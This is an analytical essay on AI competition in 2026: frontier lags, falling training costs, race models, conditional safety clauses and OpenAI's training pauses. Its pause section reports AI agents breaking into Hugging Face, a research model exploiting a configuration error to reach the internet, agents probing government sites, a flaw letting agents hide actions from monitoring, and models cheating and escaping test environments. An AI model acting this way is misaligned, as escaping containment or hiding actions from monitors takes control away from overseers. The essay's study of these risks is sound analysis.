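In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one scale. Users' ratings suggest that more developers are near the frontier. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI almost level on these ratings in March, with Alibaba and DeepSeek a little behind (Stanford HAI, 2026). But the ratings reflect which answers people prefer, and two models can please users equally while differing a lot on hard tasks.

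By mid-August 2026, eight developers had released models that beat 153.1, the best score of early December 2025, according to scores published by Epoch AI. This is one way to count the developers within a year of the frontier. In the table, the lag is the time between the release of a developer's best model and the first release of any model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Country | Best score by mid-August 2026 | Lag at release |
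| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 162.5 | none |
| OpenAI | US | 161.7 | none |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 4 months |
| Google | US | 157.1 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 5 months |
| xAI | US | 156.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Meta | US | 155.2 | 6 months |

The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, so the order of the lower six means little. Positions also change quickly. Google had set the December 2025 record.

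Two more developers have probably joined since August. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Ergo matched, on a different index, a level Anthropic had reached in June. The Chinese company Z.ai had narrowly missed the cutoff with a score of 152.0, but has since released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. No developer outside the United States and China was close. The best model from Mistral, in France, scored about what the leader had scored 16 months earlier.

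The companies in this group also differ in whether they release their models' *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and make up the finished model. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon have released the weights of leading models. Epoch AI's records show that Alibaba released some models in 2025 but kept its flagship closed. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also released weights, but OpenAI and Google did so for models well below their best. The most capable models are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, found that the top four models on one index in September were closed and the next four were open.

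Perhaps none of these developers can yet build a system that could cause a catastrophe. METR's researchers judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough. If the dangerous level of capability is just above today's frontier, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably reach it first. The other developers in the table would follow about half a year later if their lags stayed the same.

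### Why the group grows

Pilz and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, *f_h(i)*, and the quality of the training methods, *f_a*, determines how good a model those operations produce:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test fell a little under fourfold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

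A fixed level of performance takes less investment each year, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). A fixed investment also buys better performance each year, so developers who had already reached that level move past it (the *performance effect*).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with a dangerous capability, X. The large investor can do so after one round of improvements, the company after a second and the individual after a third. By then the large investor's models are far better and may have a second dangerous capability, Y, that nobody else can reach yet.

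An agreement among a few of the richest developers could therefore cover most dangerous capabilities when they first appear, but over the next few years it would cover a shrinking share of the developers able to produce them.

Leading developers keep their advantage only while better performance is still useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and smaller developers could catch up. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the leaders will eventually have no better version of it to use in defence. They could still run more copies of their systems than anyone else, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would be enough where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

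### How fast the cost falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article by Roodman and Bye (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, much faster than 3.6-fold. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, over three years. In one example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

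The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline also slows after a score is first reached, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of the decline may not reflect better technology, since AI companies have been selling access at a loss.

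These figures measure the cost of using a model, but the number of capable developers depends on the cost of building one. The cheap model in the science example came from OpenAI, which had a frontier developer's chips, staff and methods, so its low price does not mean that a small newcomer could have built it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of development falls only about threefold a year. That rate fits both the image classifier and GPT-3. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price.

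The difference matters a great deal after a few years. Suppose that training a system with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today.

| | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After one year | $333 million | $77 million |
| After two years | $111 million | $5.9 million |
| After three years | $37 million | $455,000 |

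A developer with $100 million to spend could build the system after about 25 months at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one. After three years at the slower rate, many well-funded companies and nearly every government could afford to build it. At the faster rate, small firms and some individuals could also afford it by then. The slower rate is probably the better guide to who could train such a system, provided they also had the staff and the methods. The faster rate is more relevant to who could afford to run a system that someone else had built and released.

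### How far behind the followers are

Cost models predict only roughly when followers will catch up, but researchers can also measure the *lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance and the date a given follower attains it. The most recent measurement is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, the lag is measured back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Since Kimi is Chinese, the best Chinese model was at most 93 days behind by this measure.

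The lag depends on the day of measurement and the index used. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure and about 130 days behind on Epoch AI's index. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January at four months.

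*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single set of tests works well for comparisons over several years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Old tests become so easy that they no longer separate the best models, which makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

The lag in specific skills matters more for estimating danger than the lag in general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking after its release in June 2026. It performed about as well as a Claude model from February on short tasks, and like one from the previous November on longer attacks against simulated networks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in the institute's earlier tests. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight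 model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

Reports differ on whether China is catching up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the gap between the top Chinese and American models at around 3%, the smallest on record. A month and a half later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. They could both be right, since the first figure is a difference in scores and the second is a possible future delay. In Raschka's figures, Kimi's score was 8% below the leader's, which corresponded to a lag of three months.

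Based on public information, the best followers are roughly three to seven months behind the leaders. The true lag is longer if the leaders have better models that they have not released.

### Methods, answers and theft

When a leading developer publishes a training method, every other developer can use it without repeating the failed experiments that came before. Leading developers now publish less, and Pilz and colleagues expect methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. An agreement to stop publishing would therefore slow other developers down but not stop them.

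A follower can also ask a leader's model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This method, *distillation*, gives the follower examples of good answers, which are often expensive to produce. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 screen for attempts to do this. Ahmed lists export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese developers may fall behind. There is little public evidence on how much of the followers' progress depends on distillation. If much of it does, restraint by the leaders would also slow the followers, who would have no better model to copy.

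Stealing a model's weights removes the lag, because the thief gets the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, not to train it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

### When a developer releases its weights

Releasing a model's weights has much the same effect as a theft, except that anyone can get a copy. A company that sells access to its model online can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, each user decides what to do with them, and the developer cannot take them back.

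The model's built-in refusals don't solve this. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove them, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that they are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Users don't need a data centre either. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

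Suppose that nine of ten developers restrict their systems and the tenth releases a dangerous model. If a thousand groups download it, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Persuading the tenth developer not to release the model would have prevented this risk. After the release, an agreement would have to cover all thousand groups, most of which nobody could identify.

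This calculation fits misuse best, because different groups want different things. Misaligned power-seeking is more likely to be correlated across copies of a system, because they all have the same objectives. Releasing the system still increases the danger from misalignment, because somebody will probably give a copy the money, tools and internet access that a careful developer would have withheld.

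Once copies of a model are public, capability restrictions hold up better than deployment restrictions, because the copies lack the knowledge the developer left out. A user could try to train that knowledge back in, but would have to find the material and know how to use it.

Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence against OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Supporters of open models currently have the stronger political position. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of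 2026 and decided against it.

Developers that release their models' weights are currently some months behind the leaders. During that gap, a new dangerous capability exists only in closed models, and a few companies could agree to restrict it. If the current pattern continues, the gap will close when one open-weight developer catches up and releases its weights, whatever the others have agreed.

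### What keeps the group small

Staying at the frontier costs more each year, even though reaching any fixed level of capability costs less. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Few companies can raise tens of billions of dollars a year, so the frontier may well have fewer developers in 2028 than it has now.

Rising costs at the frontier limit how many developers can build a dangerous system only if the capability needed to cause a catastrophe rises with the frontier. If defenders could defeat any system weaker than the best, only the two or three leading developers could build a dangerous one. But if systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, higher frontier costs don't stop the developers behind the frontier from reaching that level.

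Chips are a more reliable constraint, since being unable to buy them holds a developer back at any level. The supply is concentrated, and export controls restrict what China can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the leaders with much less computing power, which suggests that better methods, distillation or both can make up for part of the shortage.

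Leaders can also slow followers by keeping their best models private. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they may not know that a new capability is possible. But secrecy also hides how far the leaders have got. If a company passes the dangerous level with a model it uses only internally, governments and rival developers may keep negotiating about who will reach that level first, unaware that one company already has.

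## How competition wears down voluntary restraint

A holdout can do harm long before its system can cause a catastrophe. Developers that restrict their systems may lose customers, staff and their place at the frontier to the holdout. The more they lose, the more reason they have to relax their restrictions.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, because its system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

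A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The price is an extra risk of *ε* whenever it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

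se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

If five teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 all start at a safety level of 0.9, a team that cuts its own level by 0.01 gains 0.0045 and loses 0.002, so it cuts, and the others have the same reason to. They stop at 0.4, where the gain and loss from another such cut are both 0.002 and the chance of disaster is 60%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because every team would have done better if all five had stayed completely safe. Each could then expect a value of 0.2 instead of 0.08.

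In this model, one careful team can do very little to reduce the chance of disaster. If one of the five teams chooses complete safety and the others stay at 0.4, it wins only about 3% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 58%. If four choose complete safety, the fifth has less reason to hurry. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.7, which leaves roughly a 10% chance of disaster. Partial restraint could therefore work quite well if it lasted, but each of the four careful teams could do better for itself by cutting its precautions.

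The results change when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', strong teams can afford to be careful while weak ones gamble. Each chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is:

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its caution depends on its lead *Δ* over the runner-up. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, which is the most care it can take without tempting the runner-up to take more risk and overtake it. The chance of disaster is:

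1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) otherwise

The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases when *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

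More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. With ten teams, however, the risk is 34%.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Developers today are probably closest to the last column of the table, because anyone can look up how their released models score. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep such information private, but note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

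The model simplifies the race to a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another. It also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly, so a developer that dismissed the danger would cut its precautions further than the model predicts.

### Why competitors do not always race to the bottom

Carlsmith thinks real developers could fall into a similar feedback loop, in which one accepts more risk to keep its position, its competitors do the same, and eventually each has to tolerate still more risk or drop out. He also points out that even without a race, a company that deploys a risky system keeps the profit and bears only part of the possible harm, much as a company that burns coal bears little of the damage to the climate. Unlike climate damage, an AI catastrophe could quickly hurt the people who made the decision. That might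 not deter them, because any one deployment may add only slightly to the danger, and people have often risked their lives for power, glory or their country.

Selling unsafe products can also be very expensive. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Household robots that killed people's cats would be hard to sell. These incentives work best against systems that misbehave openly, and Carlsmith worries more about systems that behave well enough to be attractive.

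Carlsmith's counterexample is the drug industry, where customers, regulators and courts may have set a minimum standard that no company can profitably ignore. In the race model, this would be a minimum value for *s*. If that minimum were 0.9, the five teams above would all choose 0.9, and the chance of disaster would be 10% instead of 60%, however much they disliked each other.

I think the drug example shows what AI is missing more than it shows that competition is harmless. A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, and a regulator sees the trial results before anyone can buy it. AI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before there was a product for a regulator to approve, and their victim wasn't a customer.

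The commercial stakes are also unusually high. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American developers and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China if they slow down alone. Eliminating competition would have its own drawbacks. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

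### Use that moves to rivals

Some of the activity a restrained developer gives up will move to unrestrained developers. This is called *leakage*, a term also used in climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push factories into another.

Suppose one developer withdraws systems that account for 40% of all use of dangerous AI. If its customers stopped using such AI, the public's exposure would fall by 40%. If three quarters of that use moved to rivals instead, exposure would fall by only 10%.

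The result is worse if the rivals are less careful. With the same leakage, the withdrawal doesn't reduce the total risk if each use of a rival's system is a third riskier than the use it replaces. If it is twice as risky, the total risk rises by about an eighth. A developer that is safer than its rivals can therefore increase the danger by leaving the market, and companies often give this as a reason to stay. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the company being right about how safe it is.

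Leakage also depends on the kind of restriction. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 sent fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model, so most customers had little reason to leave. Customers who do leave need another developer with a comparable system. If the restrained developer is four months ahead, its rivals can't fully match its best system for about four months.

There is little direct evidence of how much usage shifts to competitors when an AI developer holds back, but the available figures show how much pressure a developer can be under before it restrains itself. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relays that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of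 OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. This gap opened before OpenAI's first pause in training, so restraint didn't cause it, but the gap made any pause harder to justify to investors.

A shortage of chips could limit leakage for a while. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because its Astra model was using so much computing power. If rivals are also short of capacity, they can't take on all the customers of a developer that withdraws.

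### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

The leading developers have allowed for competitive pressure in their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework each describe the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. All three companies have at some point reserved the option to do less if other developers don't adopt similar safeguards.

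The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version made loosening much easier. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised the policy to separate what it planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

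In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did so. This was the broadest of the conditions, because rivals could trigger it without doing anything dangerous, simply by not adopting similar safeguards.

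OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached the most conditions. It could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But it would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as deployment.

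The reasoning behind these clauses, that one more dangerous system matters little once another exists, holds only if the other system is very dangerous. In the earlier example of ten developers, restraint by the first hardly lowers the total risk if each has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it helps almost as much as restraint by the last if each has a 1% chance. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival is slightly reckless therefore adds nearly the full amount of its own risk.

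OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other. But if every company adopted the same clause, a single reckless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. The policies would then make safety close to a weakest-link problem, where the outcome depends on the least careful company, even if the risks themselves didn't combine that way.

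### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

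The later pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI contained the incident, paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models.

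Reports differ on how long the pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, which would mean it began around 20 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision to pause a few hours after a disclosure on 25 September, which would mean the pause lasted less than a week.

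OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed it. Training resumed without internet access. Even a short pause was therefore useful, including to people outside OpenAI, but it didn't settle whether the company's systems were secure. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

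There is no public sign that a rival stopped training to match OpenAI's second pause, in September. Anthropic had also paused some advanced training, but *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported this on 2 September, well before OpenAI's pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. The US government offered no help either. President Trump told reporters that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

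*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure, and it had a reason to stress the harm because it was arguing for shared rules that would stop cautious companies from falling behind. The lasting damage seems to have been small. By November its GPT-6.2 Astra was again level with Anthropic's best model, and the 11-day pause was only about an eighth of the three months by which the closest open-weight developer trailed. A six-month pause would be a much harder test of voluntary restraint.

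Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company has paused. 刘 notes that some commenters suspected the August announcement was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. If rivals suspect the same, a pause gives them little reason to follow.

OpenAI's leaders don't seem to think unilateral pauses are enough. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting earlier in September, Sam Altman, its chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause together with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared standards exist. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out a tension between this hope and Pachocki's view that the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. A company that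 holds both views can always cite defense as a reason to end its pause.

### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that they can also encourage safety. Anthropic's founding idea was to be both careful and commercially successful, so that other companies would have to compete on safety. They could copy its published safety methods without giving up much. If they ignored its responsible practices, they might lose recruits, customers or favourable press. Amodei says this has worked in recruiting, where people's reasons for choosing Anthropic made rivals take more interest in its practices.

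This is Amodei's own account of private conversations, and he has an obvious interest in it, but there is some public evidence of imitation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Companies may also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic's broader exception clause about rivals came out in October 2024, and the other two companies had comparable ones within six months.

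Amodei's more recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts with the kind of access employees have. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting them without waiting for anyone else. Within days, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman had come out in favour of independent auditors and shared standards, and the White House later endorsed similar steps for the whole industry. It is hard to know how much of this was Anthropic's doing, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed politicians and the public, and OpenAI had let METR and Redwood carry out their pilot review earlier in the year.

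Evaluators cost much less than holding back a profitable model. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, but his best examples of rivals following its example involve practices that required much smaller sacrifices. A race to the top could plausibly spread testing, reporting and monitoring but do little to spread capability restrictions.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, about the race to the bottom and believes his concern is genuine, but objects that Amodei is asking the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

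Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what their colleagues at Anthropic earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the company's backers match its staff's pay, the evaluators aren't independent. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

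METR's conduct since then counts somewhat against the charge that it is captured. In its October review, it called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. But METR could only publish its opinion and had no power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything.

Karpf is less fair to Amodei on regulation. The September essay called for governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. Karpf would reply that Anthropic favours rules it already follows. That may be true, but a rule can help the company that proposed it and still make its competitors safer.

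The bigger weakness of the race to the top is that it works only on developers who care about losing business or staff to Anthropic. A company that competes with Anthropic for engineers and cautious business customers has a reason to match its practices. A state laboratory, or a developer that gives its models away and recruits in another country, has much less reason to do so.

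## How much time partial restraint buys

If the leading developers stop and the others continue, someone will probably still build a dangerous system, but later. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the others are and how quickly they advance without leaders to follow. How much the delay improves safety depends on how people use the extra time.

### From a gap to a delay

Suppose systems become dangerous 20 points above the leaders' present score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the followers are 7 points behind the leaders. The 20 points is arbitrary because nobody knows where the dangerous level is, but 7 points is close to the gap between Anthropic and the lowest-scoring of the eight developers near the frontier in mid-August 2026.

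According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leaders would reach the dangerous level in 1.4 years. If the leaders stopped today, the followers would need to gain 27 points to reach that level.

| Followers' speed after the leaders stop | Time until they reach the dangerous level | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 points a year | 1.9 years | 0.5 years |
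| 10 points a year | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 points a year | 5.4 years | 4.0 years |

If the followers match the leaders' old pace, the delay equals their six-month lag, wherever the dangerous level lies. Pausing for longer than six months gains no further delay, because the followers reach that level first. If the followers are slower, each point takes them longer than it would have taken the leaders, so the delay grows with the distance to the dangerous level. If they gain 10 points a year, the delay is 1.3 years when that level is 20 points above the leaders and 1.8 years when it is 40 points above.

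The faster AI progresses, the sooner followers can close a given gap. If AI now advances at 28 points a year, followers moving at that speed would close a 7-point gap in three months.

### When followers depend on leaders

Followers may well slow down once the leaders stop, because some of their progress comes from the leaders' methods and models. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a follower's speed into two parts. Its own research adds *a* points a year, and copying adds *δG*, where *G* is the gap to the leader and *δ* is the rate of copying. Copying slows down as the gap closes, since there is less left to copy. If the leader stops when the gap is *G₀*, the follower draws level after a time *T*:

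T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The table applies this formula to a follower 7 points behind that was advancing at 14 points a year. Once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy and must cover the last 20 points through its own research.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from copying | Time to draw level | Time to reach the dangerous level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 months | 1.9 years |
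| Half | 8 months | 3.6 years |
| Four-fifths | 12 months | 8.1 years |

Eight years is surely too long, because the follower's own research would speed up as it got more chips and better models, and it would put more effort into its own ideas once it could no longer copy. But the table shows that the delay depends heavily on the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, which nobody has measured well. Gan estimates this share at about four-fifths by assuming that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up with a stopped leader.

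*America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, suggests that if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, a slowdown by American companies alone might slow everyone, with no treaty needed. The post acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. It also notes that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would protect their lead but do little about dangers that begin inside the companies.

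A leader can slow down and still stay ahead. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the last row of the table, that minimum is only 2.8 points a year. The gap would still shrink, leaving the leader less and less time to respond if something went wrong.

### What the time is worth

Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because nobody had a good plan for the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do cheat and break out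 of their test environments, so researchers can study this behaviour directly and test remedies.

The time can also go toward better evaluation, which developers need in order to tell whether a system is dangerous and when to stop. Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how society should use AI.

However, a year or two is more than the leaders can gain by stopping if the followers continue at their current pace. Amodei seems to accept a limit of this kind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Measured lags are three to seven months, so a delay of a year or two would require slower followers, a longer lead or an international agreement.

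Trying to lengthen a lead may make an agreement harder to reach, and the extra months help negotiation only if the other side wants to negotiate. Amodei's essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile response, which came within two days.

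Gan uses illustrative numbers to show how much difference safety research makes. In the scenario, the leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a follower six months behind. Many of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the assumptions interact and are not forecasts.

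If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research chips to safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If it instead uses all its chips to serve customers during the pause, the chance is 71%. Most of the benefit of pausing therefore comes from the safety work.

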